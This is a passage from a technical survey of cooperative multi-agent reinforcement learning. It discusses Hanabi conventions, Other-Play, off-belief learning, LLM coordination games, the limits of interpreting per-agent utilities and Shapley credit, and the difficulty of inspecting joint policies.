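For example, QMIX's 97% win rate with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots could reflect a memorised routine for one opening position. The experiment shows that a high win rate on these maps can't rule out that a team ignores what it sees, but it doesn't prove that normally trained teams do so.

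Ellis and colleagues also found that they could predict a trained QMIX team's Q_tot from the time step alone, usually with an error of 5–10% of its average value. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because if every battle goes much the same way, the values at a given step will be similar even for a team that reacts to everything it observes.

SMACv2 randomises the unit types and starting positions for each battle, and open-loop policies failed on all of its maps. With full observations, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half of the evenly matched battles but very few of those with 20 units against 23. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) makes the same criticism of SMAC and proposes a version with noisy observations and more varied starts.

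### Memory and reactions

Agents with memory can work out roles during the task. Suppose two identical agents play the XOR game ten times and can see each other's previous choice. They can flip coins until their choices differ, then keep repeating those choices. This scores about 9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5 for flipping coins throughout. One shared network is enough because the agents' local histories differ from the first success onwards.

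Memory can also let a robot learn from the absence of a signal. Suppose the two robots that have to declare "done" while facing each other take turns signalling, robot 1 on odd steps and robot 2 on even steps, so that their signals never interfere. A robot that receives nothing on its partner's turn can then infer that they aren't facing each other, whereas without the schedule "no signal" could have three different causes. If they are facing each other, each has received a signal after two steps, and both can declare on the third.

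Another training run might produce the opposite schedule, which works equally well. But if robot 1 from one run is paired with robot 2 from the other, both emit on odd steps. Their signals interfere every time, so neither robot picks up anything.

Agents that can see each other can react instead of following a schedule. For example, an agent can wait when it sees its teammate on the bridge. StarCraft units often need to concentrate their fire on one enemy. Since they see much of the same battlefield, they can do this by all applying the same rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy in range. A reaction comes at least one step late, though, so it can't help in a single round of the XOR game.

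Fu and colleagues removed this delay by letting agents choose in turn and see the choices already made. Two Marines facing one enemy then learned to stand still and take turns shooting. The enemy kept turning towards whichever Marine had just fired, and died without reaching either. Marines with separate policies never learned this, and kept moving to stay at a safe distance. But choosing in turn requires agents to share their actions at every step, so execution is not decentralised.

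Reacting is also harder when the agents see different things. Ellis and colleagues created a variant of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it, while the others may never see it even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the battles when every agent could see all the enemies in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first agent was guaranteed to see each enemy. Some of that drop must come from having less information. To make up for it, the agents would have to reveal what they know through their actions, and neither algorithm learned to do this well.

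### When a hint means more than its words

Hanabi is mostly a game of signalling through actions. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team has eight tokens and regains one by discarding a card or completing a colour. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order.

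In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) describe a player whose partner points out a green card. The rules guarantee only that the card is green. But if the two have agreed to reveal a card's colour only when it is playable, the hint also means "play this card". This convention works only if the partner avoids giving such hints about unplayable cards and the player is willing to act without knowing the card's rank.

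Agents that train together can develop conventions without an explicit agreement. If one agent happens to play hinted cards slightly more often, hinting at playable cards becomes more rewarding, which in turn reinforces playing hinted cards. These conventions may have nothing to do with a hint's literal content. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card.

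In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) recorded how agents responded to each hint over 1,000 games and found two incompatible conventions. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

### Other-Play

To find such clashes, researchers compare self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they play with agents from other training runs. For two-player teams A and B, the cross-play score is

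XP = ½ [ J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2) ]

where J is the expected return and the subscripts mark the two roles. In the XOR game, every well-trained team has a self-play score of 1. Two teams with opposite conventions have a cross-play score of 0. MAPPO's 23 to 24 points in Hanabi are self-play scores, so they don't show how its agents would do with strangers.

Other-Play changes training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. The paper illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger has only a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so the expected score is 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both strangers can single out from the description of the game.

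Other-Play finds it by maximising the average of

J(π_1, φ(π_2))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. In every training game, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so "blue means play the leftmost card" no longer works. The 2020 experiments trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs.

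| Training method | With own partner | With agents from other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD scores almost perfectly in self-play but nearly always fails with other partners. Other-Play greatly improves results with other partners, but they improve even more without Other-Play if agents are also trained to predict whether their own cards are playable. This extra task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about a card.

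Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with one Other-Play agent and one self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting numbers, so a good score with such similar agents doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

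Other-Play rules out conventions that depend on a particular colour, but agents can still learn other arbitrary conventions. One agent in the experiments learned to use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The relabellings must also be specified in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them instead. Agents trained with 11 learned transformations scored 23.59 with partners altered by those same transformations, which is a narrower test than playing with agents from separate training runs.

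### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning controls how agents interpret one another's past actions. It starts from a fixed policy π_0, usually random play, and trains a new policy π_1 as if π_0 had chosen every action so far and π_1 would choose every action from now on. If a hint that a card is green was given at random, it reveals only the card's colour, so π_1 learns to attach no hidden meaning to it. π_1 still learns to give useful hints, because the partner's later actions also come from π_1 and can make good use of the information.

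For Hanabi, the algorithm first trains a network to guess a player's hand from that player's local history, assuming that all past actions were random. At each step, the algorithm draws a possible hand from this network, simulates the player's action and the partner's reply, and uses the result as the training target.

The resulting policy is level 1. Level 2 repeats the process with level 1 as π_0, so its agents assume that a hint came from a partner sharing useful facts. Later levels each repeat the process with the previous level as π_0. For a given π_0 and a fixed amount of randomness in the policy, each level has exactly one solution, so in theory all training runs produce the same policy.

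The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The colour-hinting agent is a reinforcement learner that the researchers steered towards colour hints, and the human-like agent learned by imitating people's games.

| Method | Own partner | Other runs | Colour-hinting agent | Human-like agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
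| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

At level 1, agents can score almost 21 points without conventions. By level 4, the agents do about as well in self-play as those trained with Other-Play, and nearly as well with agents from other runs. Their score with the human-like agent is almost twice Other-Play's, but more than 7 points below self-play.

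The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. If players act at the same time, the algorithm has to put their actions in some order, and the result may depend on that order. In the XOR game, the agent placed second assumes that the first acted at random, so it has no reason to prefer either action. Both agents therefore choose at random and score 0.5, which is the best possible score for strangers with no agreed meaning for "action 1".

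### Recent results with unfamiliar partners

A much simpler method has since outperformed these specialised ones in cross-play between training runs. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025) trained agents with ordinary independent PPO and a larger bonus for randomness. In Hanabi, a bonus weight of 0.05 was enough to set a new record, with cross-play scores close to self-play scores. Fu and colleagues had used 0.01 for most of their policies.

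A small game shows why this works. Two agents score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Self-play settles on A or B, and an agent from a team that settled on A scores −2 with an agent from a team that settled on B. But with a partner that chooses at random, A and B each score (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0.33 on average, while C always scores 1. A large bonus keeps the agents close to random during training, so every run learns to prefer C. After training, each agent takes its most probable action.

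Forkel and colleagues prove that above some bonus weight, all runs converge to the same policy, although the proof assumes the policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network. The shared policy can be bad. In Yokai, a newer benchmark, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree also led to extremely poor play.

Cross-play usually pairs agents from the same code, which may make them more alike than agents from independent developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by varying the network type, learning-rate schedule and other details of Other-Play in Yokai. Across the 11 versions that played well enough, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This is reassuring, but one group wrote all the versions and tested only one method in one game.

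Agents still have difficulty coordinating with people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like Hanabi agents from more than 147,000 games on a website whose players follow a written collection of conventions. People averaged 23.37 points with each other in the sample of two-player games the researchers released. The researchers tested several methods with the human-like agents, including off-belief learning and a language model, and concluded that playing well with such partners is still a significant challenge.

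Language models learn conventions from human writing, which might help them coordinate. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), one Grok 3 Mini agent joined Hanabi teams of o4-mini agents. The mixed teams' scores fell between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3, rather than collapsing as SAD's did. The evidence is preliminary and comes from a single pair of models.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that models can still disagree about which convention is natural. They used a game from the off-belief learning paper. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. In one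 game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" naturally means cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it means dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5.

More capable models did not reliably do better, and some small ones chose the safe option almost every time. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. It paid to reveal the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

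Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short written rule against relying on any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With this rule, the models consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. The rule also reduced failures in most of the other games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in about half for GPT-5.2. But in games where the players had time to develop a convention during play, the rule made them keep choosing the safe option instead.

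## What per-agent values do and do not reveal

An agent trained with VDN or QMIX computes a utility for each of its actions at every step, and anyone with access to its network can log these numbers. Training does not guarantee that they measure the agent's contribution to the team or the reward it expects, though either interpretation can be roughly right.

### The evidence from Fetch

The best evidence for reading utilities this way is a plot by Sunehag and colleagues of a trained VDN team playing part of a game of Fetch, in which the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. The plot marks which agent earned each reward. The learning algorithm received only the team's total, yet each agent's utility generally rose before that agent's own pick-ups and drop-offs. At one point, for example, agent 2's utility rises sharply just before the agent drops off an item.

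Someone with only the two utility curves could have made a good guess at which agent was about to score. But the curves come from a single plot of a game in which every reward follows from one agent's action. Sunehag and colleagues also state that they do not require the utilities to be action-values for any particular reward.

### Offsets that change nothing

The formula that Wang and colleagues derived for VDN's utilities includes an offset for each agent. These offsets can take any values that add up to zero across the team. In the game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 8, VDN gave both agents a utility of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. We can add 100 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtract 100 from agent 2's:

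| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Q_tot if both choose B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.75 | 3.25 | −0.75 | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| Shifted | 99.25 | 103.25 | −100.75 | −96.75 | 6.5 |

Both agents still choose B, and each joint action has the same Q_tot and training loss in both rows, so no amount of data could distinguish the rows. Someone inspecting the second row might conclude that agent 1 was responsible for the team's success and agent 2 was harming it.

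Wang and colleagues ignore the offsets because these don't affect the agents' choices. That is reasonable when studying how a team learns, but not when comparing its agents.

The offsets depend on the networks' starting weights and on the details of training. The simplest case is a VDN that stores its utilities in tables. Each update changes the utilities of the two chosen actions by the same amount, so the difference between the two agents' average utilities never changes. If both tables start at 0, the averages stay equal, whatever each agent contributes. Suppose the team earns 10 if agent 1 chooses A and 0 if it chooses B, while agent 2's choice makes no difference. VDN then learns utilities of 7.5 and −2.5 for agent 1, and 2.5 for both of agent 2's actions, which is half the team's average payoff even though agent 2 contributes nothing.

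The differences between one agent's own actions are more informative, because the offset cancels. Here they correctly show that agent 1's choice is worth 10 points and agent 2's is worth nothing. But in general these differences are averages over what the teammates did in the training data. In the game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 8, each agent's value for B is 4 higher than its value for A. Switching from A to B gains 7 points if the partner chooses B and 1 if the partner chooses A. Since the trained partner always chooses B, choosing A by mistake would lose 7 points, and an inspector who relied on the gap of 4 would underestimate the loss.

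Per-agent utilities can also lead agents to the right choice when their sum is wrong for every joint action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example where the team gets 8 if both agents choose A, −12 if they differ and 0 if both choose B. With data spread evenly over the joint actions, VDN values these outcomes at 0, −4 and −8. Every value is off by 8, but both agents still choose A. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in trained networks on the Climb Game, a small matrix game that tests coordination. The best VDN run gave the right joint action the highest value but misrepresented the others. QMIX also misrepresented the joint values and found the best action only in a few outlier runs.

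### When the offsets have less freedom

The shift by 100 works because the agents have separate utilities and both can observe which situation they are in. If they share one network and give it identical inputs, their offsets must be equal, and since the offsets must also sum to zero, both are zero. The shift becomes possible again if the input includes an agent identifier, or if the observations always distinguish the two agents, because the network can then add 100 for agent 1 and subtract 100 for agent 2.

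Hidden information also limits the offsets. With two agents, the offsets must cancel for every pair of local histories that can occur together. If agent 1's offset rose whenever it picked up an item, agent 2's would have to fall at the same moment, which is impossible if agent 2's history doesn't reveal the pick-up. The offsets can therefore vary only with information in both histories, such as the time step. In larger teams, they can vary with information shared by just two of the agents. When every agent's observations determine the global state, the offsets can differ in every state.

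This makes the Fetch plot more convincing, because its agents shared weights and could see only a few squares. Arbitrary offsets are therefore unlikely to have produced the rise in each agent's value before its own rewards.

Per-agent values can still credit the wrong event when two events coincide. In the best Fetch strategy, one agent reaches the pick-up point as the other returns to the drop point. If a pick-up and a drop-off always happened together, even a shared network could wrongly attach 5 points to the pick-up and 3 to the drop-off, and the sum would still be right. Random exploration produces cases of one event without the other, but these become rarer as the team gets better at taking turns.

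### Scale and ranking in QMIX and beyond

QMIX's mixing network rescales each agent's utility by an amount that depends on the global state, so a larger gap between an agent's utilities does not necessarily mean that its choice affects Q_tot more. Suppose agent 1's best action leads its second-best by 3, while agent 2's leads by 0.5. If Q_tot has a slope of 0.1 with respect to agent 1's utility in this state and 4 with respect to agent 2's, switching to the second-best action would lower Q_tot by 0.3 for agent 1 and by 2 for agent 2. In another state, the slopes could be reversed.

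Deployed agents have neither the global state nor the mixing weights, so their logs contain only the 3 and the 0.5. We can't use these numbers to fairly compare two agents, or two moments for the same agent. Even their scale is arbitrary, because doubling all of an agent's utilities and halving the weights that multiply them leaves Q_tot unchanged.

*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes StarCraft teams trained with QMIX and QPLEX in which the unit responsible for kiting (drawing enemies along while staying out of their reach) had the lowest value. Kiting is an important tactical role, so a low value is poor evidence that an agent is idle.

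Methods that cover the full IGM class leave even more open. Baisero and colleagues write the class in a general form:

Q_tot(h, a) = w(h, a) · f(A_1, …, A_n) + b(h)

Here A_i is agent i's advantage, as in QPLEX. The function f is 0 if every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise. The weight w can be any positive number, and b can be any number. Baisero and colleagues prove that this form can represent every Q_tot that satisfies IGM.

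This means that very different utilities can produce the same Q_tot. QPLEX can represent the payoff of −12 in Son and colleagues' game with an advantage of −1 and a weight of 20, but an advantage of −1,000 and a weight of 0.02 would give the same payoff. An agent could also swap its ranking of B and C without changing Q_tot. The utilities still show which action an agent would take if its favourite became unavailable, but IGM gives no reason to think that action would be a good one.

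For a given Q_tot, the methods therefore determine different amounts about an agent's utilities in a given situation:

| Method | What Q_tot determines | What remains free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VDN | The differences between the agent's actions | The offset |
| QMIX | The order of the actions, wherever the mixing function isn't flat | The offset, the scale and, to some extent, the spacing |
| Full IGM methods | The best action | Everything else |

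### Policies that contain no values

A deployed MAPPO agent outputs a probability for each action rather than computing utilities, and these probabilities are not estimates of reward. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two agents can give their preferred actions similar probabilities even when the expected returns differ greatly.

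An agent can assign a high probability to an action even when the choice makes little difference to reward. For example, in a one-step task where training has fully converged with a randomness bonus of weight 0.01, a 90% to 10% split between two actions corresponds to a difference of only 0.01 × ln 9 ≈ 0.022 in expected reward. Real training may stop well before convergence, so the probabilities also reflect how long it has pushed the policy in one direction.

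MAPPO's critic estimates a single return for the whole team. If the estimate falls from 12 to 7, the team's prospects have worsened, but the drop doesn't show which agent, if any, was responsible. Gross and colleagues' testing method looks for disagreement between agents' values, so it does not apply to MAPPO, where agents normally share the critic and there are no separate estimates to compare.

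Some actor-critic methods do learn a separate reward for each agent. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams that receive feedback only at the end of an episode. Their algorithm compares completed episodes to learn a reward for each agent at each step. It trains the critic on a weighted sum of these rewards, which serves as the learned team reward, and trains each agent's policy on that agent's part.

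Here too, one agent's reward can rise and another's fall without changing the total. In controlled tests, the researchers shifted the per-agent values while keeping the learned team reward fixed, and each agent's credit changed as their theory predicted. Unlike VDN's offsets, these shifts can affect what the agents learn, because each policy update uses that agent's own credit. Bui and colleagues prove that constant offsets are harmless if the updates use complete returns. Offsets that vary with the situation can push the policies away from what the learned team reward favours.

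### What an archive adds

Developers can discard the mixing network or critic after training, but an auditor would benefit if they kept it. With QMIX's mixing network, its hypernetworks and a recording of the global states, the auditor can recompute the slopes and convert utility gaps into estimated changes in team value. In the example above, the auditor would find losses of 0.3 and 2. The auditor can also replace one agent's recorded action with another and check how Q_tot changes. VDN needs no such archive, because its Q_tot is the sum of the agents' utilities.

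An archived MAPPO critic can help an auditor find when an episode started to go wrong. The auditor computes the critic's estimate at every step and looks for sudden drops. This also takes the settings the developers used to rescale the critic's targets, because without them the estimates are in the wrong units. COMA's critic is more useful for examining individual agents, because the auditor can use it to compare one agent's alternative actions while the other agents' actions stay fixed.

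But these networks can be wrong in the same way as the policies they trained. In Son and colleagues' game, QMIX valued the best joint action at −8.1 when it was worth 8. An auditor who relied on the archived mixing network would conclude that the agents were right to avoid that action. The archive is good evidence of what guided training, but it is not an independent check on the result. The networks' estimates are also least reliable in situations that were rare in training, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

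Outside a simulator, the global state that these networks take as input may not be recorded. *QLLM* (2025) describes mixing networks as often hard to interpret. Neither a mixing network nor a critic shows which observation prompted an agent's action or what convention the agents were following.

### Could Shapley values give utilities a meaning?

One could reply that utilities lack a clear meaning only because VDN and QMIX were not designed to give them one. Several other training methods aim for the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff. Each agent's share is the amount it raises the payoff when it joins the team, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join.

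*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each earn 4 alone, and agent 3 earns 1. Agents 1 and 2 earn 11 together, either of them earns 8 with agent 3, and all three earn 14. The Shapley values are 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. A simpler rule credits each agent with what the team would lose without it, but these credits are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 rather than 14.

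The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Agents with interchangeable roles get equal shares.
- An agent that never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- The shares for two tasks combined are the sums of the shares for each.

VDN guarantees only the first, since its utilities add up to Q_tot. The third fails for the agent above, which had a utility of 2.5 without affecting the payoff.

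Even an exact Shapley value depends on what absent agents are assumed to do. Suppose agent 1 opens a gate and agent 2 carries an item through it, which earns 8 points. If absent agents stand still, neither agent can earn anything alone, and each gets a share of 4. If absent agents act at random, the gate might be open half the time, while a random carrier never delivers. Agent 2 can then earn 4 points on average without agent 1's help, so the shares become 2 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. Both splits are correct under their own assumption about absent agents.

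Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) adapted this idea to Q-learning in *SHAQ*. Their algorithm minimises the square of

r + γ Σ max Q_i(h_i′, ·) − Σ δ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)

where δ_i is 1 if agent i took its best action and a learned number otherwise. When every agent takes its best action, this is exactly VDN's error, so the same offsets make no difference on those steps. The algorithm also receives only the team's reward and never observes what a smaller team would earn. Its connection to Shapley values therefore rests on theoretical assumptions, including that any two separate groups do at least as well together as apart. Ji and colleagues caution that the Shapley interpretation effectively requires a convex game, a still stronger condition that real multi-agent tasks may not meet.

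Under the theory, when every agent acts optimally, each gets an equal share of the joint value, whatever its role. In the three-agent example, the shares would be 4.67 each instead of 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. An agent that never affects the outcome would get the same share as the others, although its Shapley value is 0. Wang, Gu and colleagues say that an extra offset term accounts for such agents. But under their conditions, no offset can be negative and a positively weighted sum of the offsets must be zero, so every offset must be zero.

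Their experiments look better. In a hunting game where two predators have to capture prey together, the values followed a sensible order:

| What the predators were doing | Their values |
| --- | --- |
| Capturing prey together | 4.29 and 4.06 |
| Next to prey but not capturing it | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| Far from any prey | 2.47 and 2.84 |

In a battle between three Marines on each side, a Marine facing away from the enemy and out of range had a value of 0.84, which the researchers treat as close to zero. They judged these values by looking at a few situations, and did not compare them with Shapley values measured by removing agents. When all three Marines acted optimally, SHAQ gave them almost equal values, but so did VDN, QMIX and QPLEX. In more complicated battles only SHAQ's values stayed equal, and an inspector can't use equal values to tell which agent did more.

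Calculating Shapley values directly during training is difficult because the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each additional agent, reaching 1,023 for ten agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a team of language models, in which a planner directs workers, and approximates each agent's Shapley value by leaving that agent out. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. The approximation is therefore a useful training signal, but such credits need not add up to the team's reward, as the example with shares of 6, 6 and 3 shows. Learning values for so many groups can also make training unstable, so *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains the values to satisfy Shapley's conditions directly.

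Researchers also disagree about whether the Shapley value is the right rule for dividing credit. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that Shapley-based methods treat the whole team as a single group, even when a task calls for several smaller ones, and proposes a different rule. Ji and colleagues' rule can have many solutions. In one of their examples, credits of −4, 1 and 1 satisfy it, but so do −3.5, 0.5 and 1. They therefore add a preference for balanced credits, which reflects the designers' choice rather than what the agents did.

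An inspector can measure Shapley values on the finished team by replacing some of the agents with a chosen default policy in a simulator. This method doesn't use the agents' utilities, so it works for MAPPO teams too.

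## Why a joint policy is harder to inspect than one agent

Utilities and critics explain only part of a trained team's behaviour, so an inspector also has to study the policies themselves. Any neural policy is hard to interpret, and a team is harder because its behaviour also depends on how several policies interact.

### One corridor, three kinds of control

Suppose a warehouse has a corridor that is only wide enough for one robot, and crossing it takes five steps. There is a parcel at each end, and each has to get to the other end. Three systems could do the job:

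- A single robot carries one parcel across and brings the other back.
- A central controller steers two robots, one from each end. Its network receives both robots' observations and sends commands to both.
- A CTDE team also has a robot at each end, but each acts on its own local history, and neither can see into the corridor from its starting point. The west robot enters at once. The east robot waits for five steps and then enters.

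| | Single robot | Central controller | CTDE team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a decision can depend on | Everything the robot has observed | Everything both robots have observed | Only what that robot has observed |
| Why the east robot waits | There is no second robot to wait for | The same network has sent the west robot in | The west robot's policy is to enter first |
| What happens if a different robot replaces the west one | Does not apply | The controller receives the new robot's observations and may adapt | The east robot keeps a policy that fits its old partner |

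Similar corridors serve as test cases in robotics. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) includes one where two robots must decide when to enter and which one retreats if they meet.

Much of the difficulty is the same for all three systems. A network's weights have no labelled meanings, its memory is a list of numbers, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict. Explanations are also hard to check. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) points out that there are no known correct explanations to compare them with.

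How much harder a joint policy is to inspect than one agent depends on how much each agent can observe. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that a central policy is trivial to split up if every agent observes the full state. Each agent can then work out the whole joint action and carry out its own part, so an inspector could study one policy for the whole team. The corridor robots can't do this because neither observes enough of the state.

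### Reasons that lie in another network

Someone who inspects only the east robot's network might find that the robot counts to five and then goes. This describes the policy correctly, but the number five makes sense only because the west robot enters first and needs five steps to cross. Someone who sees only recordings might instead conclude that the east robot waits until the corridor is clear. That explanation would fit every recorded run but would be wrong, because if the west robot were slower, the east robot would still go after five steps and the two would collide.

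The best evidence that this happens in trained agents comes from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025). In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and they share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent normally observes what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The researchers also trained "blind" agents that observed nothing, and later replaced two of the four agents with fixed-policy agents.

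| Agents | Score with original partners | Score after the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| With observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well because the whole team can settle on predictable actions. Agents that received observations learned much the same behaviour, and their actions had little statistical connection to what they observed or remembered. An agent's predictions were right because of its teammates' policies, so inspecting only its own network could not reveal why.

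The networks were capable of relying more on their observations. When Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point, the agents with memory learned to do so. The main experiment is also limited as evidence about CTDE, because it used independent PPO without parameter sharing and because few real tasks let agents earn reward by making themselves predictable.

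A fault can also be spread across several policies. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) shows robots with learned policies getting stuck at a doorway because each gives way to the other. Giving way is sensible if the other robot then goes, so an inspector who examines only one robot may find nothing wrong. The robots started moving again when a planner briefly coordinated a few of them.

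### No network has to contain the plan

The corridor team's plan is "west first, then east", but neither robot's network has to contain the whole plan. The west robot's network only has to encode "enter", and the east robot's only has to encode "wait five steps, then enter". A central controller produces both commands from one network, so whatever coordinates them is in that network, even if it is hard to find.

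Parameter sharing narrows this difference. *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two physically identical robots that start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, where one has to give way to the other. Robots with separate policies learned this in 20 training iterations, while a shared policy needed about 300. The shared policy used the robots' relative position and velocity to determine which one should give way. An inspector could in principle find that whole rule in one network, whereas separate networks may each contain only one robot's role.

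In *Egocentric Team AI*, Hans, Wang and Ustun argue that central critics make the problem worse. If the critic receives information about the whole team, training puts less pressure on each policy to represent the team's situation. They give no experimental results for this, only a proposed experiment in the video game Doom. The argument also fits poorly with Lyu and colleagues' proof that accurate central and local critics change the policies in the same way on average.

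If a plan is spread over several networks, an inspector may have to study them together. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measured how much the internal activity of one agent's network reveals about another's. Their twelve agents formed three groups and earned reward for matching the choices of their own group. Partway through one experiment, two agents swapped groups. The reward dipped and then returned to its old level, so it no longer showed that a swap had happened, but the measured links between the networks matched the new groups in all five runs.

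In a second experiment, each agent trained alone to copy one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, so a method that grouped agents by behaviour reported three coalitions, although the agents had never interacted. The measure based on internal activity did not produce these false coalitions.

These results are weaker evidence of a hidden plan than they may seem. In the swap experiment, the members of a group received the same target as input, so their networks' activity would be linked even if no agent had learned anything about another. Recording which agents' choices matched would probably have revealed the swap too. The agents were also very small and were not trained with CTDE. The corridor example proves that a plan can be spread over several networks, but none of these experiments measures how often this happens in CTDE teams.

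### Who had observed what

Suppose that in one run out of ten, the west robot is late and is still in the corridor after five steps. The east robot enters on schedule and the two collide. The east robot could not see the west robot from the entrance, and given what it had observed, there was a 90% chance that the corridor was clear. An overhead recording shows both robots, so the east robot appears to drive straight at its partner. Accepting a 10% risk is a different fault from ignoring a visible obstacle, and would need a different repair.

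An inspector therefore has to reconstruct what each robot had observed at each moment. For a single agent, a belief state can summarise this information. It gives the probability of every possible state of the environment and contains everything in the agent's history that matters for predicting the future. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, knew of no equivalent for a team, because each agent is also uncertain about what the others have observed and believe. Pooling the robots' logs gives the inspector a better picture of the warehouse than either robot had.

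It may be impossible to merge the agents' logs into a single timeline. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider agents that act without a shared clock and record only their own tasks. If one log lists "picked up parcel A" and the other "picked up parcel B", a reader can't tell which happened first. Synchronised clocks would solve that problem, but a reader would still need a separate account of each agent's information, which follows from the definition of a Dec-POMDP.

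### When one changed action changes the others

An inspector could test what the east robot's waiting achieved by rerunning the episode and making that robot enter at once. If the west robot repeats its recorded actions, the two collide in the middle. If the west robot instead uses its policy to respond, it may detect the east robot and back out, and the team loses only a few steps. Both reruns are legitimate, but they give very different estimates of how much the waiting mattered.

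When a single agent's action changes, its later actions change too, but they all come from the same policy. In a team, the effect can pass through any agent's action at each step. Over ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes through two agents and almost 10 million through five, counting only routes that pass through one agent's action per step.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduced a way to measure the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extended this method and applied it to a simulation of sepsis treatment, in which an AI system recommends a treatment at each step and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one case where treatment failed, the researchers estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician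 had overridden the AI at step 10.

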